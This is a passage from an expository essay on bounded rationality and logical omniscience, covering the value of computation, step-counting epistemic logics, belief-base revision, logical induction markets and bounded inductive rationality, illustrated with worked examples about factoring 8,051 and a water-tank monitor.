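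Garber's method makes the doubt hard to express, since conditionalizing on a sentence raises its credence to 1, and no later conditionalization can lower it again. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a gentler rule for observations that leave some doubt, such as a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight. The observation fixes a new credence in one claim, and the agent adjusts the others to fit. If the division raises the system's credence that 83 is a factor to only 0.999, its credence that 8,051 is prime becomes

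0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0.904 ≈ 0.001

A second division could then move it in either direction.

### When a calculation is worth its cost

Return to the point where the system has ruled out 2, 3 and 5 and its credence that 8,051 is prime is 0.417. Suppose that it will win £10 for correctly guessing whether the number is prime. It should guess "composite", which is right with probability 0.583. If it first divides by 7, it finds a factor with probability 1/7 and is then sure to guess right. Otherwise its credence in "prime" rises to 0.486, and it still guesses "composite", which is now right with probability 0.514. Its overall chance is

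1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 0.514 = 0.583

The division by 7 has gained it nothing, because it guesses "composite" whatever the result. If it is also prepared to divide by 11, it finds a factor with probability 17/77. With the remaining probability of 60/77 its credence in "prime" reaches 0.535, so it switches its guess:

17/77 × 1 + 60/77 × 0.535 = 0.638

The two divisions together raise its chance of winning by about 0.055, which is worth 55p. It needs the second division only if the first leaves a remainder, so it expects to do about 1.86 divisions. The plan is worthwhile if each division costs less than about 29p.

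The value of the same calculation changes with the bet. Suppose someone offers the system a ticket for £4.50 that pays £10 if 8,051 is prime. At a credence of 0.417, the ticket is worth £4.17 to the system, so it declines. If dividing by 7 leaves a remainder, the ticket is worth £4.86, and the system buys it for an expected profit of 36p. The probability of a remainder is 6/7, so the division by 7 alone is now worth 6/7 of 36p, or about 31p.

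These sums are examples of a theorem that Good published in 1967, although Pettigrew thinks that the statistician Leonard Savage clearly knew it by 1954. The theorem compares choosing an action now with choosing after learning which of the results E₁, E₂ and so on has occurred. Let U(a) be the expected utility of action a now, and U(a | Eᵢ) its expected utility after result Eᵢ. Then

Σ P(Eᵢ) × max over a of U(a | Eᵢ) ≥ max over a of Σ P(Eᵢ) × U(a | Eᵢ) = max over a of U(a)

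On the left, the agent picks the best action for each result, while in the middle it has to pick one action for all of them, which can't be better. The last step holds for the same reason as the martingale property, because the expected utility of a fixed action, averaged over the possible results, equals its expected utility now. So free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, and it improves the decision only if some result would change what the agent does. If getting the information reduces expected utility, the agent should get it when the difference between the left and right sides is greater than that reduction.

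Pettigrew also gives a version of the theorem in which the agent cares about accuracy instead of money. If error is measured as the squared distance between credence and truth, a common choice, dividing by 7 reduces the expected error from 0.243 to 0.214, even though it can't change the guess. An agent that values accurate credences for their own sake may therefore have a reason to divide, but it needs a way to weigh the gain in accuracy against the cost of dividing.

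In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to the design of programs. Their programs treat a computation as an action, whose value is the expected improvement in the program's next choice minus the loss from the delay. Comparing every possible sequence of computations would usually take longer than the computations themselves, so they simplified the problem by looking one computation ahead. This can make a program stop too early. In the guessing game, a program that evaluates the division by 7 alone finds that it takes time and brings no benefit, so it stops and guesses "composite". It would continue if it evaluated the divisions by 7 and 11 as a pair, but then it would have more combinations to compare.

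Skipper and Bjerring also object that Hacking's agents need not show any logical ability. Pettigrew replies by appealing to the value of computation: such an agent is irrational if it skips reasoning that is worth more to it than the time and effort involved. A short inference takes almost no effort, so an agent rarely has an excuse for missing it. He can also hold a logic teacher to a higher standard than a first-year student, since the same proof takes the teacher less effort. The theorem requires logical omniscience of an agent that can reason instantly and effortlessly, but it doesn't require that agent to know every fact about the world, because observations would still take time or effort.

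This reply depends on the system's starting credences, which Hacking's theory hardly restricts. If the system began with a groundless credence of 0.999 that 8,051 is prime, it would expect even a complete factorisation to improve its chance of winning the £10 by only 0.001. If the divisions cost more than a penny, it would rationally refuse to do them, even though they would correct its error.

Pettigrew also leaves open how an agent gets from its premises to the result on which it conditionalizes. In the example of 8,051, each division is a single event that takes a known amount of time, but dividing involves many smaller steps, and the system could run out of time partway through a division. He suggests that Skipper and Bjerring's model, which counts the steps an agent can take, could supply the missing account of how the agent reaches the result.

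## Logics that count the steps of reasoning

Logicians have built several theories of how an agent reasons step by step. In these theories, an agent already believes some consequences of its stored beliefs and comes to believe others only after further steps.

Take a program that monitors a water tank and has four stored beliefs:

- p: the inlet valve is open (from the valve's log).
- p → q: if the valve is open, water is flowing through the pipe.
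- q → r: if water is flowing through the pipe, the tank is filling.
- ¬r: the tank is not filling (from a level sensor).

Any three of these are consistent, so the program can find the conflict only by combining all four. It uses modus ponens, the rule that infers B from A and "if A then B". One application gives q and another gives r, which contradicts ¬r. The program has found this contradiction without a new reading from the valve or the sensor, and now has to choose which belief to withdraw. AGM theory can't describe this process, because a closed belief set with these four members contains every sentence from the start.

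### Awareness sets

In 1987 Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern added an awareness set to the possible-worlds model of belief. In their model, as summarised in *Explicit belief, Justification terms and Quasi-consistent evidence* (Galema, 2025), an agent implicitly believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible. It explicitly believes a sentence if it implicitly believes that sentence and has it in its awareness set.

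Without ¬r, the program implicitly believes r from the start, because r is true in every world that fits the other three beliefs. Its awareness set at first contains only those three, then gains q after one step and r after the next, while the worlds stay the same.

The basic logic doesn't explain how sentences enter the awareness set, and it allows the set to contain r without q. No possible world makes all four beliefs, including ¬r, true, so a program that considers at least one world possible fails to believe at least one of them. As Galema notes, explicit beliefs in this logic can't be inconsistent. Dropping the requirement of at least one world doesn't help much, because the program would then implicitly believe every sentence, and its explicit beliefs would be the contents of its awareness set.

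### Active logic

In Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis's active logic, which they first called step logic, an agent has a belief about what time it is and updates it at every tick of a clock built into the logic. At each tick, the agent also applies its rules once to everything it believed at the previous tick. In a simple version, it keeps its other beliefs unless two of them directly contradict each other. If two do, it drops both and records the contradiction in a new sentence, Contra.

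With modus ponens as its only rule for drawing conclusions, the program goes through these states:

| Time | Beliefs, apart from the time |
|---|---|
| 0 | p, p → q, q → r, ¬r |
| 1 | p, p → q, q → r, ¬r, q |
| 2 | p, p → q, q → r, ¬r, q, r |
| 3 | p, p → q, q → r, q, r, Contra(2, r, ¬r) |

At time 3 the program carries neither r nor ¬r forward. But it still had q and q → r at time 2, so it derives r again by modus ponens, while it has no way to derive ¬r. Under these simple rules, the program in effect rejects the level sensor's reading, although the log or either conditional could equally be wrong. To avoid this, the program would also have to suspend the beliefs from which it derived r.

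The rules also affect where the contradiction first appears. Suppose the program can also use modus tollens, which derives ¬A from "if A then B" and ¬B. It then derives both q and ¬q at time 1, so the first contradiction is about the water in the pipe instead of the tank. The stored beliefs are the same, so where a contradiction first appears is a poor guide to which belief is false.

In active logic, a contradiction doesn't immediately lead the agent to believe every sentence, because the agent draws only a limited number of conclusions per tick. The drawback is that there is no simple description of what the agent believes at a given time, so one has to run the rules tick by tick to find out. The amount of work per tick can vary. If the program could also join any two beliefs with "and", it could form 16 conjunctions at the first tick and 441 at the second.

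### Belief bases and the choice of what to withdraw

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed a theory of revision for belief bases, which are sets of beliefs that need not include everything that follows from them. Hansson calls a group of beliefs a kernel if it is inconsistent but removing any one member would make it consistent. To make a base consistent, the agent finds every kernel and withdraws at least one belief from each. The tank program's base has one kernel, which contains all four beliefs, so withdrawing any one of them makes the base consistent.

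| Belief withdrawn | What the other three imply | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| p | The valve is closed | The log is out of date |
| p → q | The valve is open but no water is flowing | The pipe is blocked |
| q → r | Water is flowing but the tank is not filling | The tank leaks |
| ¬r | The tank is filling | The sensor is faulty |

In each case the remaining beliefs imply that the withdrawn one is false. To stay neutral about the valve, for example, the program has to withdraw another belief as well as p. Logic alone doesn't determine which row of the table to choose, so the program needs further information, such as how often sensors of this type fail.

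Adding q and r to the program's base as ordinary beliefs distorts the choice. There are then three kernels: {r, ¬r}, {q, q → r, ¬r} and the original set of four beliefs. Withdrawing ¬r breaks up all three, but withdrawing p requires withdrawing q and r too. A program that favors small changes would therefore reject the sensor reading simply because it had stored its own conclusions.

Galema's remedy is to give each belief a label that records its derivation. If the stored beliefs have the labels a, b, c and d, in the order above, then q has the label b·a and r has the label c·(b·a). Together, the labels of r and ¬r list the four stored beliefs that could have caused the contradiction. Galema builds on earlier work that allows an agent's evidence to be inconsistent as long as it doesn't contain an explicit contradiction. The program's beliefs meet this condition until it derives r.

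The way beliefs are written in a belief base affects what remains after one is withdrawn. A base with p and q as separate entries has the same consequences as a base with the single entry "p and q". But withdrawing p from the first leaves q, while withdrawing it from the second removes the only entry, so q is lost too. Hansson's definitions use the full consequence relation to identify the kernels, so they describe the choice the program faces but not the steps it takes to discover the conflict.

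### Impossible worlds with a cost for each rule

Solaki (2021), in *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners*, combines impossible worlds with a limit on how much an agent can reason. An impossible world here is a list of sentences that may omit some of its consequences. An agent knows a sentence if it is true in every possible or impossible world that the agent has not ruled out.

Each time the agent applies a rule, it uses resources such as time and memory. It can apply a rule only if it recognises the rule as valid and has enough resources left. Applying the rule adds the conclusion to every impossible world that contains the premises. If the conclusion directly contradicts something in a world, the agent rules that world out.

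In Solaki's example, Alice knows that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. She sees an A on one card and a 7 on another. She has 5 units of time and 4 of memory. She first uses modus ponens to infer that the A has an even number on its back, which takes 1 unit of time and 2 of memory. She then uses modus tollens to infer that the 7 has no vowel on its back, which takes 3 units of time and 2 of memory. She now has 1 unit of time and no memory left, so she can't apply either rule again. The numbers are illustrative, but psychologists have found that modus tollens is harder for people than modus ponens.

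Solaki's model concerns knowledge, and nobody can know four sentences that contradict each other. Suppose instead that the tank program knows the first three and has not ruled out an impossible world that contains them together with ¬r. Suppose also that it starts with as much time and memory as Alice, and that each rule uses as much of them as it does for her. Applying modus ponens once adds q to that world. Applying it again would add r, which contradicts ¬r, so the program rules the world out. If only worlds with r remain, the program now knows that the tank is filling, and it has 3 units of time and no memory left.

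Here the contradiction eliminates a world without forcing the program to withdraw anything. If we used the same rule for belief and this were the only world left, the program would have no worlds and would believe everything, as in Hintikka's theory.

The budget also can only shrink, so the program can't free memory by discarding its intermediate work. Solaki proves that replacing the impossible worlds with a set of sentences attached to each possible world, much like an awareness set, doesn't change which formulas are valid. The main advance over Fagin and Halpern is therefore an account of how sentences enter the set and how much of the budget each one uses.

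### How one-step competence becomes omniscience

A bounded agent may miss remote consequences of its beliefs, but it seems reasonable to expect it to notice contradictions only one step away. In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, Bjerring shows that this requirement makes an agent omniscient if all worlds are complete, meaning that for every sentence, each world contains either the sentence or its negation.

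Let w be a complete world with no contradiction that an agent could discover in one step. Now suppose that someone claims to have a longer proof that derives A and ¬A from sentences in w. We can check the proof line by line:

1. The premises are in w.
2. Suppose that every line so far is in w and that the next line, L, follows from them by one rule. If L were not in w, then ¬L would be, because w is complete. An agent could then derive L in one step and find that it contradicts ¬L. But w has no contradiction of that kind, so L must be in w.
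3. The same reasoning applies to each later line, so A and ¬A are both in w. That is already an explicit contradiction, which w can't contain, so no such proof exists.

So no proof of any length derives a contradiction from w. Since w is also complete, it is an ordinary possible world. An agent that rules out every world with a one-step contradiction is left with only possible worlds, and therefore knows every logical truth.

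The tank example shows how completeness does this. The program needed two steps to derive r from its four beliefs. But a complete world that contains all four must also contain either q or ¬q. If it contains ¬q, that contradicts p and p → q. If it contains q, modus ponens gives r, which contradicts ¬r. Either way, the contradiction is only one step away. Similarly, a complete world in which 8,051 is prime must contain an error in some particular line of the arithmetic.

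The line-by-line version covers proofs in which every line is a premise or follows directly from earlier lines, but some proofs also use temporary assumptions. *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces* (Bjerring 2010) gives an argument that doesn't depend on the form of the proof. Suppose a complete world never contains both A and ¬A, never contains A and A → B together with ¬B, and contains ¬(A → B) only when it contains both A and ¬B. Its sentences then follow the truth tables for "not" and "if … then", so they can all be true together. An inconsistent complete world must therefore break one of these three conditions, and each violation is easy to spot.

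This argument doesn't apply to incomplete worlds. If a world contains only the program's four beliefs, one step of reasoning can't produce a contradiction, because the world contains neither q nor ¬q. Solaki's impossible worlds can be incomplete in this way. Bjerring objects that such worlds may also omit obvious truths, such as "q or not q", and that this is as bad as containing obvious falsehoods.

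Adding all the obvious consequences to an incomplete world brings back the original problem. Bjerring and Skipper point out in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* that a world containing every one-step consequence of its sentences contains the next line of any proof from them, then the line after that, and so on to the end. Likewise, on any theory of belief, an agent that already believes every one-step consequence of its beliefs believes all their consequences.

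Jago accepts that every agent that isn't omniscient misses some trivial consequence of its beliefs. He argues that it is never determinate which one it misses, so nobody can correctly accuse the agent of a particular oversight. This is hard to accept for the tank program, because an engineer who treats its memory as a record of its beliefs can see that at time 0 the memory contains p and p → q but not q.

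### Competence as an ability

Bjerring and Skipper conclude that a competent agent doesn't have to already believe the obvious consequences of its beliefs, as long as it can quickly come to believe them. If someone asks the tank program whether water is flowing, the question can prompt it to derive q and answer "yes".

They write ⟨n⟩B A for "after some n steps of reasoning, the agent believes A". Their main theorem adds up the steps. Suppose C follows from premises A₁ to Aₖ within n steps, and the agent can come to believe each premise Aᵢ in mᵢ steps. The agent can then come to believe C in

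n + m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ

steps. The program already believes p and p → q, so it can believe q after 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 step. It can believe r after 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 steps, because it needs one step to reach q and another to use it.

This avoids the collapse because the program doesn't believe q just because it can derive q. If the program can take only one step before answering, it can say that water is flowing but not that the tank is filling. Once it has derived q, its belief state has changed, and it can derive r in one more step.

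Solaki objects that nothing in the theory explains why the limit should be n steps rather than n + 1. The theory also counts every step equally, although some inferences are harder than others. Solaki's own model needs a budget instead of a number of steps, but researchers could at least try to estimate by experiment how large the budget is and how much of it each inference uses.

In Bjerring and Skipper's theory, agents can add beliefs by reasoning but can't remove them. After two steps, the program can believe both r and ¬r, and the theory doesn't specify how it should respond. One could add a rule that lets the program infer anything from a contradiction, or choose a logic that blocks such inferences, but neither would help it decide whether to distrust the log or the sensor.

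### Agents that repair their own assumptions

Cignarale and Kuznets (2023), in *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery*, focus on the repair. They study distributed systems, in which processes coordinate by exchanging messages or sharing memory. The designer builds in assumptions about which situations are possible, and Cignarale and Kuznets call these the agents' a priori beliefs. If an agent's observations conflict with these beliefs, it has no possible worlds left and believes everything. An agent that should do one thing if a condition holds and the opposite if it doesn't would then have to do both.

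Normally the designer would correct the assumptions and restart the affected parts. Cignarale and Kuznets instead let the agent build two new models while the system is running. A trial model represents how things might really be, and the agent selects a nonempty set of its worlds to treat as possible. A backup model represents how the other agents see the situation, and is often the model the agent used until that model failed.

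The agent then matches worlds in the trial model with worlds in the backup model. Matched worlds must agree on the basic facts and on what the other agents can tell apart. If another agent considers something possible in a backup world, that agent must also consider it possible in the matching trial world. The agent then adopts the result privately, without changing the others' beliefs.

They illustrate this with three children, a, b and c, who have been playing in the mud. Each can see the others' foreheads but not her own. From past experience, they all assume that at least two of them are always muddy. Today only a is muddy. She sees two clean foreheads, which contradicts the assumption because she is the only child who could be muddy. The other two each see one muddy forehead and one clean one, so each wrongly concludes that she is muddy too.

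Nobody tells child a anything, but she relies on what she sees. Her trial model replaces the old assumption with a weaker one, that at least one child is muddy. She sees that the others are clean, so she concludes that she is the muddy one. Her backup model keeps the old assumption, so she can also work out that b and c each believe they are muddy. When their father asks every child who knows whether she is muddy to step forward, all three do. Child a expected this, but b and c can't explain it, so they must now revise their own assumptions.

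Cignarale and Kuznets prove that an update of this kind always makes the agent's beliefs consistent and leaves the facts and the other agents' beliefs unchanged. The beliefs are consistent because the agent is required to select at least one live possibility, so their consistency doesn't show that the agent guessed well. If agent a had dropped the old assumption without replacing it, she would have been unsure whether she was muddy. Cignarale and Kuznets suggest ways to search for a replacement, such as trying weaker assumptions in turn, but give no fixed procedure, because an agent can't tell from a contradiction which assumption caused it.

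Their agents are also logically omniscient within their own models, so agent a notices the conflict immediately, whereas the tank program would first have to derive q and r. A complete account of such a program would need a logic that counts the steps to the contradiction and a method for choosing the repair.

In another version of the example, all three children are clean. Child a again sees two clean foreheads, makes the same update and concludes that she is muddy, but this time she is wrong. The other two make the same mistake, and all three step forward, as each expected. Each child's beliefs are consistent, so nothing prompts her to revise them again. Each also believes that the other two have become inconsistent, and Cignarale and Kuznets conclude that no later communication can correct the error.

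## Logical induction

The logics that count steps describe when an agent reaches a conclusion, but not how confident it should be beforehand. An agent that relies on proof alone can only distinguish sentences it has proved within its budget from those it hasn't. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to give such an agent something like probabilities for sentences it hasn't yet settled.

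*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the Dutch book argument, as Hacking's theory does. That argument rules out any credences that could lead to a sure loss. But to know that a ticket on 8,051 being prime is worthless, a bettor first has to find the number's factors. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that no bettor with limited computing power can win unlimited amounts from the system while risking a limited amount.

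### Sentences as shares

Logical induction treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market with a share for every sentence of arithmetic. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner posts a price for each sentence every day and must buy or sell at that price, so a credence of 0.75 in a sentence means trading its share at 75 cents. P_n(φ) is the price of the sentence φ on day n.

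A deductive process is a program that releases a growing list of sentences. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Theorems with only long proofs therefore appear late.

A trader is a program that calculates how many shares to buy or sell each day, based on the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

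To judge how a trader is doing before the process has settled every sentence, the theory uses plausible worlds. A world here assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything released so far true. It may still contain arithmetical errors that nobody has exposed. If T_i stands for the trades on day i, the trader's net worth in a world W is

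W(T₁ + T₂ + … + T_n)

with each share valued at $1 or $0 according to W, and cash counted as well. Now collect these values for every day and for every world that is plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if the values have a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a reasoner whose prices meet it is a logical inductor.

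Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader's possible losses stop growing on the day the process releases the sentence, and from then on it makes 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from sentences that the process never settles. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the process then releases "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if neither φ nor ψ has a proof.

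### A market in one pattern

The number of ways to choose n cards from a pack of 2n is 2, 6, 20 and 70 for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4. It is always even, because the n cards left over are also a possible choice, so the choices come in pairs. The sentence "this number is even" stays short as n grows, but the number itself roughly quadruples each time n goes up by one, so working it out in full takes longer and longer.

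Suppose that two traders bet on these sentences in turn. A sceptic with $9 values every share at 50 cents, as if the number were equally likely to be odd or even. A pattern trader with $1 has noticed that the early numbers are all even and values every share at $1. Both follow the Kelly rule, a standard betting strategy for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. The market sets the price at which one trader wants to buy exactly as many shares as the other wants to sell. Under the Kelly rule, this price is the average of the two valuations, weighted by wealth:

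price = (1 × pattern trader's wealth + 0.5 × sceptic's wealth) / 10

The first price is (1 + 4.5) / 10 = 0.55. The pattern trader spends its dollar on 1.82 shares, which the sceptic sells. The deductive process then calculates the number and releases the sentence, so the shares pay $1.82. The pattern trader can now bet more on the next sentence, so the next price is higher.

| Sentence | Pattern trader's wealth before | Price | Profit |
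|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | 0.55 | $0.82 |
| 2 | $1.82 | 0.59 | $1.26 |
| 3 | $3.08 | 0.65 | $1.63 |
| 4 | $4.71 | 0.74 | $1.69 |
| 5 | $6.40 | 0.82 | $1.40 |
| 6 | $7.80 | 0.89 | $0.96 |
| 8 | $9.34 | 0.97 | $0.32 |
| 10 | $9.83 | 0.99 | $0.09 |

The pattern trader can never win more than the sceptic's $9, and its profits shrink as the price approaches $1. If the price had stayed at 0.55, the trader could have gone on winning forever. By the tenth sentence, the market's credence in a claim that the process hasn't yet checked is 0.99, although neither trader has proved that the pattern always holds. If one of the numbers had been odd, the pattern trader would have lost everything and the price would have gone back to 0.50.

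### How the algorithm sets prices

A logical inductor must set prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm works through a list of these traders, taking more of them into account each day. It caps each trader's possible losses by scaling down any trade that could exceed a budget. It then combines the capped traders into one, giving them smaller and smaller weights, and searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing in any world.

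Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or above would then profit at every price. The theory therefore requires the size of a trade to change continuously with the price. In the discussion under Yuan's post, Oscar Cunningham explains that a trader that switches from buying to selling at 60 cents must taper off its purchases around that price. At some price in that range, it neither buys nor sells. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument from one price to many.

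The combined trader can't exploit these prices. If any single trader could, its unlimited gains would outweigh the limited losses of all the others, and the combined trader could exploit the prices too. Therefore, no efficient trader can exploit them. The combined trader is computable but not efficiently computable, so the reasoner avoids being exploited by doing far more computation each day than any of the efficient traders.

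### The main theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues prove their theorems for any prices that meet the criterion, assuming the axioms are consistent and the process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict them.

The simplest property is convergence, which means that the price of each sentence approaches a limit. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents a share each time. The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Every theorem has a limiting credence of 1 and every contradiction has a limiting credence of 0. If φ provably implies ψ, the limiting credence of ψ is at least as high as that of φ. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute has a limiting credence strictly between 0 and 1.

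It is easy to design a reasoner that ends up certain of every theorem. It could give every sentence a credence of 0 and switch to 1 whenever a proof appeared, though its credences in sentences that the axioms can't settle would then be incoherent. Coherence in the limit is harder, but an algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 already had it. A logical inductor also has to learn provable patterns before the proofs arrive. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be theorems that an efficient program can write down, however long their proofs are. Then

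P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n grows

From some day on, the reasoner is nearly sure of the nth theorem by day n, even if the deductive process won't output it until much later. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms can't prove this in general. A logical inductor still learns to expect one of those outputs on each new input long before the program finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who began to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new unproved claims after checking enough earlier ones.

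When no efficient method can find a pattern in a sequence of statements, a logical inductor's credences match how often the statements are true. If very remote digits of π are unpredictable in this way, its credence that a given one is a 7 approaches 0.1 and stays near 0.1 until it has time to learn the digit.

The calibration theorem concerns lists of sentences that the axioms can prove or disprove. Suppose that the price of the nth sentence on day n falls between 0.75 and 0.85 infinitely often. If the proportion of true sentences on those days approaches a limit, the limit also lies between 0.75 and 0.85. If the proportion has no limit, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often. The weaker guarantee is needed because many sentences in a list can depend on the same unpredictable digit. One digit might decide ten sentences, another the next hundred, and another the next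 thousand. A credence of 0.5 in each sentence is reasonable, but a reasoner that always assigns 0.5 looks badly calibrated after a thousand true sentences in a row.

A logical inductor also comes to trust its own later credences. Let f(n) be a day after day n, and let E_n be the expected value according to the prices on day n. Then

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n[P_f(n)(φ_n)]

and the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. This is the martingale property again, but now it holds approximately and in the long run. A related theorem says roughly that if the reasoner supposes it will later have a credence above 0.95 in a sentence, its credence on that supposition is already at least about 0.95, even if it currently finds the sentence unlikely. It acquires this trust without having to prove its own reliability, which Löb's theorem makes difficult. The theorem allows for exceptions in sentences about the reasoner's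 own credences. For sentences of the form "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.8", the price on day n simply approaches 0.8.

### Are the released theorems observations?

The pricing algorithm receives theorems from the deductive process. Under the boundary test, whether these theorems count as observations depends on where the process runs. A mathematician's published proof comes from outside the system, but the deductive process has to be a program, so the system could also run it on its own hardware. The fixed-result and omniscience tests classify the theorems as inference in either case, as long as they follow from axioms the system already accepts.

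The theory doesn't require the list to consist of theorems. A process could release entries from a stored rainfall log instead. The algorithm has no separate rule for learning facts about the world, so it would treat these entries the same way as theorems.

The prices can also change when the process releases nothing new, because each day the algorithm considers additional traders and gives each trader more time to look for patterns. Someone who knew the axioms, the process and the pricing algorithm could in principle calculate every future price before the first day. Logical induction can therefore describe belief change without new evidence, although it uses earlier results much as a scientist uses observations. In the card market, for example, the calculation for three cards supports a prediction about a thousand cards.

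The criterion by itself doesn't guarantee that a reasoner learns from what it receives, because it concerns only one deductive process. A program could contain a copy of that process and run the pricing algorithm on the copy. Its prices would meet the criterion for that process, but they would be the same whatever theorems anyone showed it. To rule out such programs, we have to require that one method meet the criterion for every deductive process it might receive. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues does this, and this universality makes it a theory of learning.

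Oddly, a reasoner that used its final, perfected credences from the first day would also be exploitable under this definition. A trader could look for false sentences that the process hadn't yet refuted and buy more and more shares in them at a price of 0. The trader would risk nothing, and on each day there would be a plausible world in which its latest shares were worth a great deal. A more lenient criterion could allow such prices, but this matters less when we require a method that works with every process, because such a method has no advance information about what each will release.

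### How much the theory leaves open

A logical inductor's credences can be incoherent on any given day. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a reasoner that has not yet learned how "and" applies to two sentences gives "φ and ψ" a credence of 0.12 on day 17, but gives ψ a credence of 0.01. Dividing the first by the second would make φ 1,200% likely given ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that setting every credence to 0 on day 23 would not stop a logical inductor from meeting the logical induction criterion. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain the credence that 8,051 is prime on day 23, or on any other single day.

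"Logical Induction" argues that logical inductors learn relationships between sentences as well as individual truths, so their credences can approach coherence before they know the answers. For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. For large n, the inductor's credences in the three possible outputs for input n add up to nearly 1 by day n, even if the inductor can't tell which output is correct.

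The theorem about provable patterns guarantees that the prices are good from some day onward, but sets no useful limit on how late that day comes. The reasoner also eventually keeps up with faster lists, including one that requires it to judge n² new theorems by day n, but we can't tell from this when it starts to do so. A stricter definition of efficiency, such as allowing traders only n² steps, gives a faster algorithm that misses more patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory provides no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimates of how much computation it needs for a given task. An engineer therefore can't use the theory to predict how much a real system will improve if it thinks for another minute.

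The reasoner also cannot direct its work at a question that matters, because the process releases proofs in an order that doesn't depend on the prices. In the discussion under Yuan's post, Corfield complains that the theory does little to explain how mathematicians form a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture, which often involves noticing an analogy. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the theory's creators, replies that if an efficient program could imitate a mathematician's creative leaps, it would be among the traders, and the prices would have to become at least as accurate as its predictions. Mike Shulman, another mathematician, accepts the philosophical point but doubts that many real analogies can be written as two matching lists of sentences.

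No computable method can be coherent in the limit and also guarantee that, for every general claim such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", it will become certain of the claim once it has seen every instance confirmed. A logical inductor can learn to expect that no contradiction will turn up in Peano arithmetic within any stated length of proof, but it never becomes certain that there is none at all. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, find a similar conflict in inductive logic, which assigns probabilities to sentences as a model of scientific reasoning. For languages that include arithmetic, several natural proposals lead to probabilities that can't be defined in arithmetic. The most natural weakening makes them definable, but no program can compute them. The limiting credences of a logical inductor are also definable but not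 computable. A program can approximate them ever more closely, but it can't calculate how close it has come.

### Bounded inductive rationality

The obvious way for an agent to choose actions is to maximise expected utility using a logical inductor's prices, but these prices may be unreliable for actions the agent doesn't take. If it never takes a bet, claims about what would have happened if it had are never tested, so traders may be unable to correct a false price.

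*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of choice that avoids such claims. Its agent faces a series of decisions. For each one, the agent picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives the actual reward, a number from 0 to 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that each output a recommended option and a promised reward for it.

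The agent's reward estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must also keep testing that hypothesis by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total amount by which rewards in these tests fall short of the predictions keeps growing.

They illustrate this with bets on distant binary digits of π. In each round, the agent can take a sure payment x or a bet that pays the value of the digit, 0 or 1. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises x. Following it always yields x, so the agent can't go on rejecting it and must eventually estimate that it will earn at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, testing this hypothesis will yield 0.5 on average, so the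 agent can't go on rejecting it either. The same applies to promises closer to 0.5. The agent therefore has to earn, on average, at least the larger of x and 0.5. It can do this only by learning to bet on the digit when x is below 0.5 and to take the sure payment when x is above 0.5.

To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to its current wealth. The winner pays its bid, chooses the option and keeps the reward, so hypotheses that overestimate rewards run out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance that adds up to infinity, so a bankrupt one can eventually bid again. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some extra time is necessary.

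Their theory also handles a choice that is paradoxical for a logically omniscient agent. One option gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option an omniscient agent knows it will choose, it should choose the other. The bounded agent learns from its rewards to choose the first option almost every time.

These guarantees also hold only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could give the right odds for a bet on a single open conjecture, so a theory of bounded rationality can only require that an agent learn over many decisions. Their agent depends more on outside information than a logical inductor does. When the bet on π pays out, the agent learns the digit from the reward, much as the system learned the product of 83 and 97 from the outside calculator.

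### Heuristic estimators

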